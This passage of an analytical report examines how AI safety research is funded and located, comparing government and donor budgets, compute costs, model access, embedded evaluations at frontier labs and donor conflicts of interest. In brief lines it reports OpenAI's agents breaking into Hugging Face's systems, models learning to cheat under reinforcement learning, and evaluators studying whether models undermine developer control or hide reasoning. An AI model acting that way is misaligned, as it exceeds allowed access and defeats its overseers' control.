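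Donors' public records are also incomplete. Manifund found that Coefficient's grants database omits its grants to Resolution and Redwood Research, as well as $10 million for an institute being set up by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Those three grants alone come to at least $240 million, more than three quarters of the combined total of the five government entries.

A yearly comparison is fairer. At $1.34 to the pound, Britain's institute costs about $88 million a year. ARIA's programme adds perhaps $20 million a year if it lasts four years. Canada, Australia, Singapore, CAISI and the EU's testing contracts together add roughly $35 million, for a total of about $145 million. The other $45 million of American AI research that Almeida lists would raise the total to $190 million.

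Donors gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. The government total leaves out several countries, including France, Japan and South Korea, but it would have to triple to match what donors gave in 2025. It is also well below Coefficient's narrower 2025 figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and training. The claim that governments give more than donors was true of new promises in 2023, but it no longer holds.

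### Safety budgets compared with AI investment

The United States spends very little public money on safety for each dollar its AI companies raise. The table uses Stanford HAI's investment figures for 2025, except for Canada's, which is for 2024. It spreads Australia's budget over four years and Singapore's over five, which are guesses about how long the money has to last.

| | Public safety money per year | Private AI investment | Safety money per $1,000 invested |
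|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $88m | $5.9bn | $15 |
| Singapore | $8m | $1.0–2.5bn | $3–8 |
| Canada | $7m | $2.9bn | $2.50 |
| Australia | $5m | $2.5bn | $2 |
| United States | $10m | $285.9bn | $0.03 |
| Israel | No institute | $3.6bn | – |

Britain's figure falls to about $6 if we use the OECD's higher estimate of its AI investment. Singapore's may be too high, because its centre also works on privacy and other kinds of digital trust. The American figure is probably too low. If we add the agency's other $45 million and suppose that AI Forge funds twenty projects at $2 million each, the American figure rises to about 33 cents. To match Britain's $15, the United States would have to spend about $4.3 billion a year.

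Public spending on AI in general shows a similar gap. Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion in American government contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024, or 7 percent of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025. Britain's government AI contracts over the same twelve years totaled $1.6 billion, or 27 percent of private AI investment there in 2025, even though that leaves out grants.

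Governments do not generally make up for missing investors. Australia and Canada spend more on AI safety relative to AI investment than the United States does, mainly because their AI companies raise so little, but each spends less in dollars than CAISI. New Zealand, Chile and Argentina have even less AI investment and no safety institute. Britain stands out because its government decided in 2023 to spend heavily, and other countries of its size could have done the same.

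### Elections, security and salaries

Government funding can be as unreliable as a donor's, because an election can change a government's priorities. In January 2025 the new American administration withdrew earlier AI directives, and later that year it renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Almeida reports that Congress rejected proposed cuts of 43 percent for 2026, which preserved the wider agency's budget but did little to make that budget look dependable. A researcher deciding whether to move to another country for a three-year public project has to consider that the government may change before the project ends.

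Britain also renamed its institute in 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". The institute kept working on alignment, and the Alignment Project came after the change. Still, a ministry that pays for security research will find it easier to defend a study of cyberattacks than one of whether future models might deceive their developers. Security work can also produce results that a government won't publish. Secrecy is sensible for a method of making a weapon, but it also means a team abroad may never learn about tests it could have used.

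Governments also have trouble matching industry pay. Britain's institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service, and ordinary federal salaries in the United States stop just below $200,000. Frontier companies may spend several times as much on a safety researcher. The British institute has still hired experienced people, partly because it offers early access to new models and a chance to influence policy. It has had more trouble competing with donors. Coefficient's grant to Resolution, a group led by the institute's former chief scientist, is worth more than four times the whole Alignment Project.

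## Can a safety team outside the hubs get chips, models and staff?

Chips are the easiest of the three to get from a distance, because anyone with enough money can rent them online. Researchers almost anywhere can download capable models. A team in Buenos Aires or Melbourne will usually have more trouble hiring experienced safety researchers. It also has little chance of studying a frontier company's unreleased models in depth unless some of its staff can work in that company's offices.

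### Where the chips are

The United States had 5,427 data centres in 2025, more than the next fourteen countries combined, according to Stanford HAI. Germany had 529, the United Kingdom 523 and China 449. Australia had 314, Brazil 197 and Mexico 173. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) cites totals of about 140 and 256 for all of Africa from two listings, with 64 in South Africa.

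These counts include buildings that mostly store web pages and company records, and they count a small data centre the same as a huge one. China almost certainly has far more AI computing power than Germany, despite having fewer data centres. Chips are a better measure. Stanford HAI puts the world's supply at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, or GPU, that many AI researchers use. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 percent. The exact shares are uncertain because Epoch AI could identify only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. Still, the American share is about the same as the country's share of AI investment.

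A researcher doesn't need to live near any of these machines. Someone in Montevideo can rent a machine in Virginia or Finland from a cloud company and control it from a laptop. The machine downloads the model, runs the experiment, and sends back a results file that may be smaller than a photograph.

Agbeyangi and Lukose list three problems with relying on foreign data centres: delay, the cost of moving data, and laws about where data may be kept. These matter much less to a safety team than to a hospital or a bank. A delay of a fifth of a second is annoying when typing commands but makes no difference to an experiment that runs overnight. Safety researchers mostly use public models and invented prompts, so they rarely need to send personal data abroad.

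Slow internet also need not be much of an obstacle, because the rented machine downloads models over the data centre's own connection. A medium-sized language model, at about 140 gigabytes, usually downloads in minutes that way. It would take about 38 hours at 8.2 megabits per second, the median broadband speed that Agbeyangi and Lukose give for Africa in 2022.

For most teams, the main remaining obstacle is the cost of cloud computing. Cloud companies charge in dollars or euros, so a team with a grant in Argentine pesos could lose much of its computing budget if the peso fell. American sanctions also keep researchers in a few countries, such as Iran, from using American cloud services.

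### What eight GPUs for 90 days cost

If the Buenos Aires team rents eight H100s, the number in a standard server, and runs them day and night for 90 days, it will use 8 × 24 × 90 = 17,280 GPU-hours. Specialised cloud companies have typically charged $2–4 an hour for an H100, and the biggest cloud companies often charge more. The bill would be $34,560 at $2 an hour, $51,840 at $3 and $69,120 at $4.

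At the middle price, a $20,000 grant would pay for 35 of the 90 days. A $200,000 grant would cover all 90 and leave about $148,000, enough to employ nearly two of the team's researchers for a year at $80,000 each. Many projects would cost less, because the team can rent by the hour and switch the machines off while it reads the results.

Larger models cost more, mostly because they need more memory. A model consists of adjustable values called parameters, each of which usually takes up two bytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 70 billion parameters (140 gigabytes) needs at least two H100s. Retraining all of a model takes about eight times as much memory as running it, because the computer also has to store how each parameter should change and a record of earlier changes.

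| Model size (parameters) | GPUs to run it | Cost for 90 days | GPUs to retrain all of it | Cost for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 | $6,480 | 2 | $12,960 |
| 70 billion | 2 | $12,960 | 14 | $90,720 |
| 405 billion | 11 | $71,280 | 81 | $524,880 |
| 1 trillion | 25 | $162,000 | 200 | $1,296,000 |

These are minimums, since a real experiment also needs memory for the text the model is processing. But researchers can save money by storing each parameter less precisely, which cuts the memory needed by half or more, or by leaving the model unchanged and training a small addition to it. Eight GPUs are then enough for useful experiments on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

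Training a large model from scratch is far more expensive. Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in 2024. At $3 an hour, that would cost $93 million, nearly 1,800 times as much as the eight-GPU project. A non-profit in Berkeley couldn't afford it either. The disadvantage for a team outside the hubs is having fewer nearby funders who might pay for chips, since being near the chips doesn't make them cheaper.

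### Public computers and Nvidia's gift

Several governments offer free or low-priced time on public computers, mostly to researchers in their own country. British universities can apply to use Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips and could do the 17,280-GPU-hour project in just over three hours. American researchers can apply to the National AI Research Resource, and the EU's "AI Factories" serve European companies and universities. India subsidises GPU rental for Indian start-ups and researchers.

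A team in Buenos Aires doesn't qualify for the American, British or Indian schemes, but it could apply for time on Clementina XXI, Argentina's public supercomputer. That machine uses Intel GPUs, and most AI research software is written for Nvidia's, so the team might save money on GPU rental but spend weeks adapting its code. If a researcher costs $80,000 a year, a month of their work costs about $6,700, enough to rent one H100 for three months.

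The biggest recent gift of computing time is also limited to one country. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British AI safety researchers $250 million of computing capacity over five years, or about $50 million a year. Cloud companies in Britain will supply the capacity, and Nvidia is giving no cash grants, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). The beneficiaries include Oxford, University College London and Imperial College, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026), but Nvidia had not yet explained how it would divide the capacity between them. trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung* (2026) reports that some of it is meant for testing AI agents.

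At $3 an hour, $50 million buys 16.7 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 1,900 H100s all year. Nvidia may value its gift at a higher price, which would mean fewer hours. The promise is worth almost seven times the £27 million Alignment Project, and it goes to a country that already has more public money for AI safety than any other. It doesn't pay for salaries, so British universities will have to find other money for the people who use the chips.

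Computing credits like the ones Amazon offered through the Alignment Project could help a team in Santiago more than a public supercomputer in Bristol would, because the team can combine the credits with a grant for staff.

### Four levels of model access

What researchers can learn about a model depends on how much of it they can reach. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the ability to send a model text and read the replies "black-box" access. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and "white-box" access covers all of them. Separately, "outside-the-box" access covers material around the model, such as training data, source code and company documents. In practice these combine into four levels:

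| Access | What researchers can do | Work it permits | Where they can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send text, read replies | Testing for dangerous abilities, finding ways around safeguards | Wherever the developer sells the model |
| Open weights | Download the model, inspect it and retrain it | Interpretability, most alignment experiments | Anywhere, with enough chips |
| Internals of a closed model | Examine or change a frontier model's internal activity | Interpretability on the most capable models, checking whether a model hides its reasoning | By agreement with the developer |
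| Unreleased models and company records | Follow training, read logs, talk to staff | Finding out how problems arise, checking the company's own safeguards | Mostly in the developer's offices |

Developers offer the first level most often. Of 95 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's report, 45 were available through a paid interface for programmers. The price is the same in Montevideo as in San Francisco. A team that ran a model on 500 tasks, ten times each, using a million tokens (words or parts of words) per run, would use 5 billion tokens. At an average of $5 per million tokens, that would cost $25,000, and the team would need no chips of its own.

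But a developer can change or withdraw a model at any time, so another team may be unable to repeat the test. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, has pointed out that repeating a test may require the model's weights, its trained parameters. Developers can also suspend customers whose tests look like real attacks, and a little-known group may find it harder to get an exception than a famous one.

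Open weights solve both problems. A researcher can alter an open model for an experiment and share the altered version with others who want to check the result. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, release powerful open models, so a team in Bogotá can study models not far behind the best closed ones.

Open weights leave out much of how a developer made the model. Stanford HAI finds that developers fully released the training code for only 4 of the 95 models and kept it private for 80. A team that finds a worrying behavior in an open model often can't tell which part of the training caused it. A closed model with different training may not have the same behavior, or may show it in a different form.

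Access to the internals of closed models is much rarer. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which researchers can run any process on a model but can't copy its parameters. For example, a researcher in Nairobi could send a program that looks for a pattern inside the model, and the developer's computers would run it and return the result. Frontier companies could offer this to people anywhere, but they would have to build it securely and trust the users, because a program designed to do so might extract some of the parameters. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes this kind of access as very limited and up to each developer.

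Developers have sometimes given outsiders early access to models without having them work on site for months. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the model's written reasoning. Irregular, which has much of its staff in Tel Aviv, has also tested models before release. A team outside California can therefore do this work, at least if frontier companies already trust it.

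### Working inside the frontier companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six people from METR, the non-profit tester in Berkeley, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what the company knows about its systems and what evaluators know. The six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use the same internal tools as its risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove information in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them.

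METR's first results show that where researchers work affects what evidence they can see. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Researchers elsewhere therefore can't check the conclusions against that evidence.

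In November, OpenAI announced similar but narrower arrangements with four organisations, three of them in the Bay Area (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

| Evaluator | Home | What it will study at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Berkeley | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring systems |
| Apollo Research | Began in London | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice |
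| Transluce | Bay Area | The quality of the company's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | San Francisco | The internals of models during training |

(Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results and sometimes teaches it to cheat.)

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how its team will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, provides devices and a workspace, and has to approve each person. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. It will give the full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

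Apollo Research is sending a larger team of six to work within OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that merely look bad. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall well short of that promise. Transluce likewise says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also finds the programme much more restrictive than Altman's offer.

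Evaluators have good reasons to do this work on site. Some of the most dangerous failures could happen while a company is still training a model or using it internally, months before outsiders can buy it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument and adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. To find out whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts, for example, an evaluator has to look at the alerts and talk to the people responsible for them.

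Security is another reason. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that evaluators who work within the developer's own systems can see more, under stronger security controls. A company takes a much smaller risk by letting someone read sensitive training records in its own office, on a laptop it controls, than by sending those records to a small non-profit on another continent.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have research staff in London, so a British team could in principle do some of this on-site work there. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and Faculty, an AI company that started in London, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Some of that money could create evaluation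 jobs in other countries, but they will probably be near the developers' research offices.

A team in Latin America could afford the travel. Two people living in San Francisco for four months at $6,000 a month each would spend $48,000, slightly less than the cost of eight GPUs for 90 days. An invitation is harder to get, because a developer has to trust both the organisation and the individual people. Apollo Research and METR had already worked with OpenAI before the November agreements.

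### Where AI researchers live

AI researchers are much less concentrated in the United States than AI investment. The country received 75 to 85 percent of AI investment, but it has 42 percent of the researchers in the data Stanford HAI uses, which cover 21 countries and exclude China. The data come from Zeki, a company that identifies people who publish AI research, file patents or release models.

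| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 people | Arrivals minus departures, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 65 | +26.0 |
| India | 50,460 | 3 | −16.9 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 58 | −2.4 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 50 | +5.2 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 76 | −7.1 |
| Australia | 14,540 | 53 | −1.8 |
| Brazil | 11,100 | 5 | −3.6 |
| Israel | 5,190 | 52 | −1.9 |

Australia and Israel have about the same number of these researchers per resident, although Israeli AI companies raised four times as much per resident in 2025 as Australian ones. Brazil has twice as many researchers in total as Israel. Low investment in a country therefore doesn't mean it lacks people who could learn to do safety research.

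The last column is an average over twelve months, presumably in people per month. If so, Brazil loses about 43 researchers a year, or 0.4 percent of its total. That loss is small, but it could be serious if those who leave are the people best able to lead a research group.

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, including an 80 percent fall in the last year, according to Stanford HAI. The report's migration chart instead shows arrivals minus departures, which peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. That figure can drop because fewer people arrive or because more leave, so it doesn't confirm the 89 percent fall in arrivals. Some recent moves may also be missing, since a database built from publications records a move only when the person publishes from the new address.

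A real fall would give teams outside the United States a better chance of hiring people who would once have moved there. It wouldn't necessarily help them hire safety researchers, since a 2025 estimate put the number of people doing technical safety research full-time at about 600 worldwide. Zeki's count for the 21 countries is almost 900 times as large. A new team will usually have to hire good AI researchers and teach them safety research, which requires at least one person who already knows the field.

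### Visas and pay

In September 2025 the American government introduced a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new H-1B visa applications for skilled workers outside the country. The fee was more than the $80,000 it would cost to employ a researcher in Buenos Aires for a year. Frontier companies could easily pay it, but it would take half of a small non-profit's $200,000 grant. The fee did not apply to the O-1 visa, for people with "extraordinary ability", but that visa favours applicants with well-known publications or prizes.

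Visas are cheaper in Britain. At 2025 rates, a five-year Global Talent visa cost about £6,000, mostly for access to the health service. The lower cost may partly explain why more AI researchers moved to Britain than left in 2025, although London's jobs and universities probably matter more.

Visa costs can encourage funders to support people where they already live. A donor could hire several people in Nairobi for what it would spend on a visa, a flight and a Berkeley salary for one promising graduate from there. Hiring locally makes sense only if someone can supervise them. A few hours of video calls a week may be enough for an experienced researcher, but a recent graduate usually needs more help.

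Pay differs even more than visa costs. Anthropic has advertised salaries above $300,000 for alignment researchers, and the shares it grants them can be worth more than the salary. METR has advertised research salaries from about $250,000. The top salary at Britain's AI Security Institute is about $194,000.

One safety researcher costs a frontier company $500,000 a year by the low estimate, and a donor could employ six people in Buenos Aires for the same amount. Six capable people will get more done than one on many projects, such as writing and running a large set of tests. But a team of beginners can spend a year on a method that an experienced researcher would have rejected in an afternoon. The low salaries also stop being enough once a frontier company wants to hire someone. A researcher who earns $60,000 in Buenos Aires will find it hard to refuse $300,000 in San Francisco, even with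 much higher rent.

Training programmes tend to pull people towards the hubs as well. MATS, one of the best known, pairs new researchers with experienced ones for several months in Berkeley and London. It reports that about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety, many at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR or Britain's institute. Some would have entered the field anyway, since MATS accepts only a small share of its applicants. But the programme shows that a capable machine learning researcher with good supervision can become useful to a safety team fairly quickly.

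Some alumni start new groups instead. Apollo Research and Timaeus both have founders who went through MATS. A team outside the hubs could send a few people to Berkeley or London for training and bring them back, although some will stay there. Local programmes such as those in Buenos Aires and Australia avoid that risk, but they usually have fewer experienced mentors.

### What stops each kind of work

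The table assumes that the team has an ordinary grant and lives in a country with good access to American cloud services.

| Kind of work | Chips it needs | Models it needs | What is hardest to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing released models | Few or none | Public interface | People who can design a good test |
| Interpretability | 1 to 25 for most projects | Open weights | An experienced lead researcher |
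| Alignment experiments | 2 to 200 | Open weights | An experienced lead researcher, then chips |
| Security for business AI | Few | Public interface or a customer's system | Security engineers |
| Testing models before release | Often supplied by the developer | Early versions of closed models | The developer's trust |
| Checking a developer's training and monitoring | Supplied by the developer | Unreleased models and company records | Permission to work on site |

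Alignment theory needs even less. A mathematician working on debate, one of Resolution's subjects, can make progress with a laptop and good colleagues, and Melbourne has already produced several such researchers. A lack of money for chips can limit experiments on very large models as quickly in Berkeley as in Buenos Aires.

The ten researchers in Buenos Aires would cost $800,000 a year. Renting eight H100s around the clock for a year would add about $210,000 at $3 an hour each. Replacing one of the ten with an experienced lead researcher at a total cost of $300,000 would bring the yearly budget to $1.23 million. That is within the range of a Coefficient pre-seed grant and much less than three frontier safety researchers might cost.

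With that budget, the team could do serious work on open models and on closed models that anyone can pay to use. It could not follow a frontier model through training, but it could improve its chances of being invited to do so by publishing tests that developers want to use. The team could rent chips by the hour, but it would have to recruit a lead researcher, and failing to find one would be its biggest risk in the first year.

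## Does it harm safety work that its money comes from few places?

Depending on a few donors is more dangerous for safety work than depending on a few cities. Researchers probably benefit from working close together, but not from having their budgets rise and fall with the value of the same companies' shares. Most of the field's donor money comes from people or foundations that have owned part of Anthropic or OpenAI.

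### Cities and donors

Safety work can be concentrated by place, by funder, by both or by neither:

| | One funder | Several funders |
|---|---|---|
| **One main place** | Resolution: main office in Berkeley, $160m from Coefficient Giving | FAR.AI: based in Berkeley, over $30m from several funders |
| **Many places** | The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants: groups in at least 11 countries, all paid for by Jaan Tallinn | The Alignment Project: 60 projects in eight countries, paid for by governments, companies and donors |

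Moving Resolution's office to Melbourne would not protect it if Coefficient stopped paying.

Having several funders can also give a group less protection than it appears to. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters. They decide separately, so FAR.AI could survive a rejection from one of them. But Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Tallinn, whose fortunes fund the three, all invested in Anthropic in 2021, so a fall in its share price could affect all three funders at once. About four fifths of the $1.85 billion that donors expect to give in 2026 would come from funders whose main backers have held shares in Anthropic or OpenAI.

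A single large donor does have advantages. Coefficient agreed to Resolution's grant in six weeks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round ran less smoothly in 2026, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder. Manifund quotes Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises the grants, as saying the process caused confusion and delays, and some applications recommended by the fund's evaluators did not go through. The round also had three separate tracks, so the second funder may not have caused these problems.

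### What researchers gain from being close

The strongest argument for working near the frontier companies comes from Apollo Research, which says that some failures are visible only on site. The evidence is weaker for the other supposed benefits, better colleagues and more influence.

The best evidence on how colleagues affect productivity comes from inventors. The economist Enrico Moretti used patents to track leading American inventors from 1971 to 2007. When Kodak declined after 1996, the high-tech workforce of its home city, Rochester, shrank by about half. Inventors there who had never worked for Kodak or in photography became about 21 percent less productive, relative to inventors in other cities. The effect was much smaller across the whole country, where doubling the number of inventors in a field in one city raised each inventor's output by about 5 percent. Moretti calculated that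 spreading inventors evenly across American cities would cut the country's patents by about 11 percent.

Safety researchers mostly publish papers and code instead of patents, and a city that loses its main employer loses more than colleagues. In the life sciences, however, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that after a leading scientist died early, the scientist's co-authors published 5 to 8 percent less, adjusted for quality. The loss depended more on how similar their research was than on whether they had worked in the same place. If safety research resembles biology in this respect, a mathematician in Melbourne loses little by having close collaborators in Berkeley rather than nearby. Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement for AI safety.

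The evidence on influence is limited to individual cases. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Berkeley's Redwood Research. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), where he led a team studying the risks of advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that his new job is to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, and the document that describes how it should behave. This gives him a more direct chance to put his ideas into practice than most researchers get.

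Both cases fit the argument for proximity, but reputation could explain them equally well. OpenAI also uses tests by Irregular, which has much of its staff in Tel Aviv. Being nearby probably helps unknown researchers most, since famous ones will get a reply wherever they are.

### The FTX collapse

The failure of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX hurt safety groups in California. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the main funder of the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). Fortune (2022) puts the total at $160 million by 1 September.

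By one estimate, about $32 million of that went to AI safety between February and August. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor then and now, gave roughly $50 million in all of 2023, so a fund less than a year old had become one of the field's main supporters. On 11 November, FTX filed for bankruptcy. The fund's staff resigned the same day and warned grantees that the fund would probably not honour its promises.

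Some grantees also had to worry about money they had already received. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate try to recover many payments made in the 90 days before it filed. The estate can also pursue gifts made in the two years before filing if the company was already insolvent at the time, because it got nothing of equal value in return. A charity is therefore in a weaker position than a supplier who delivered something for the money. FTX's estate sought details of $6.5 million the exchange had paid to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, according to Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade*. Other groups had to return grants.

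Recipients with a second funder were better off. Redwood Research received $6.6 million from FTX in July 2022, but Open Philanthropy gave it $10.7 million that year and another $5.3 million in 2023. The Center for AI Safety received $4 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 and is still operating. An individual researcher who had left a job because of an FTX grant had no second funder to rely on.

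### If AI shares fell

A fall in AI share prices could affect far more of the field than the FTX collapse did, though it would be less sudden and donors would not normally ask for their grants back. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan concludes that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations" (a derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else).

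The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. The Bank warns that stress in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026 and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. Those commitments could come under strain if investors began to expect less revenue from AI.

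If AI shares lost half their value and stayed there, safety start-ups would probably be hurt first, since they need new investors every year or two. The OpenAI Foundation could keep giving, because its stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in late 2025, more than 500 times what it may give to AI safety in 2026.

Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, has less room to absorb a loss. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic who posts on X, puts the foundation's Anthropic shares at more than $7.7 billion. That figure is unconfirmed, but *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* article that also predicted Moskovitz's investment would be worth billions. If Bass is right, a halving of Anthropic's share price would cost the foundation about $3.9 billion, or nearly four years of Coefficient's AI grants at the 2026 rate.

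The biggest losses would be in money that has not yet reached anyone. In October, *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) valued the 5 percent of Anthropic's shares promised to its new public benefit fund at $48 billion. At the listing price a month later, the same 5 percent was worth $75 billion. The fund could also grow faster than the share price in a boom. Anthropic's plan, which needs shareholders' approval, would let the board add another 2 percent of the company's shares for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). A 50 percent rise from that baseline could more than double the fund's value, because its share could go from 5 to 7 percent of a company worth one and a half times as much.

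Together, the fund and the founders' pledge reported by Pollard would be worth $187 billion at the listing price. Half that amount would still be about fifty times what safety donors expect to give in 2026, although most of it will probably go to other causes. A lasting fall in the share price would therefore be more likely to stop the field's growth than to shrink it below its present size. Groups that are hiring in expectation of more money are most at risk. BlueDot, for instance, grew from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year.

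A brief fall in share prices seems to do little harm. The companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week of November 2026, then recovered part of it. On 30 November, Coefficient and Good Ventures promised another $3.5 billion to global health. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) explains that they are speeding up their giving because they expect much more philanthropic money in the coming years. Grants paid early are safe from a later crash, but after a crash AI safety would have to compete with those global health promises for the remaining money.

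Governments could make up some of the loss, since their budgets don't depend directly on AI shares. But the Bank of England also warns that rising public debt is reducing governments' ability to respond to shocks. A crash would make chips cheaper and reduce competition from frontier companies for staff, but this would help only safety groups that still had money to spend.

### Who pays the critics

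A donor who owns AI shares loses money if an evaluator's findings drive the price down. Bass argues that METR can't judge Anthropic independently because Good Ventures, the main funder of the groups around METR, holds most of its portfolio in Anthropic stock. METR refuses payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so Bass is wrong to describe it as being on Anthropic's payroll. It has also had other donors, including the Audacious Project, which pools money from many philanthropists and provided $17 million in 2024. But in 2025 METR received a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money that year came from Tallinn, another Anthropic investor.

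The donors don't behave as if they were protecting their shares. Tallinn's grant priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, according to Manifund, and such rules would probably cost Anthropic's shareholders money. Moskovitz has repeatedly said publicly that he worries Anthropic, and AI in general, is advancing too fast for society to control. Bass answers that alarm about AI advertises Anthropic's models and helps the company get regulation that suits it. That argument is hard to test, because both praise and criticism of the company would count as signs of bias.

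A more ordinary risk is that evaluators avoid some questions without anyone telling them to. A group that hopes to renew its grant might choose to investigate a company its donor doesn't own. There is no evidence that METR has done this, but it would be hard for outsiders to detect.

Two funders have rules meant to prevent such conflicts. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments and political parties active in AI policy. No single donor dominates it. This is the stricter of the two rules, but Manifund's description of it doesn't mention investors, so someone who made a fortune from Nvidia shares without ever working in AI could apparently still give. The rule is also expensive, because it excludes Anthropic's founders and staff, who may soon be among the largest donors in the world.

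Coefficient's rule is to give away the shares it gets from investing in AI companies. The shares go immediately to a charity that does no AI policy work (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). If a $10 million stake in a safety company later rose to $100 million, the charity would receive the gain.

The practice is only a default, and it covers future investments. It would not by itself require Good Ventures to give up Anthropic shares acquired earlier. Those shares are a far larger potential conflict of interest than a stake in a young safety company. Selling them and buying government bonds would reduce both the conflict and the foundation's exposure to a crash, but the foundation would miss any further rise in the share price.

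Personal ties are harder to regulate. Coefficient Giving tells its staff to refuse gifts from grantees when they can do so politely, to disclose any worth more than $50, and to get approval before accepting outside pay. Rules like these can't stop someone from hoping for a job at Anthropic, where Carlsmith later went to work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. In a field this small, a ban on such moves would exclude many of the people who know most about the work.

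Evaluators disagree about whether to charge the companies they test. Unlike METR, FAR.AI charges them. Otherwise its donors would be subsidising private companies, according to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*. FAR.AI's confidentiality agreements often prevent it from discussing tests of unreleased models, but it promises never to sign away its freedom to comment on publicly available models.

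Anthropic's public benefit fund would create the most direct dependence, because the company will own it outright and would therefore be the donor to any safety group that took the fund's money. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but an evaluator that wanted to look independent would still have to turn the money down.

### Languages, laws and local harms

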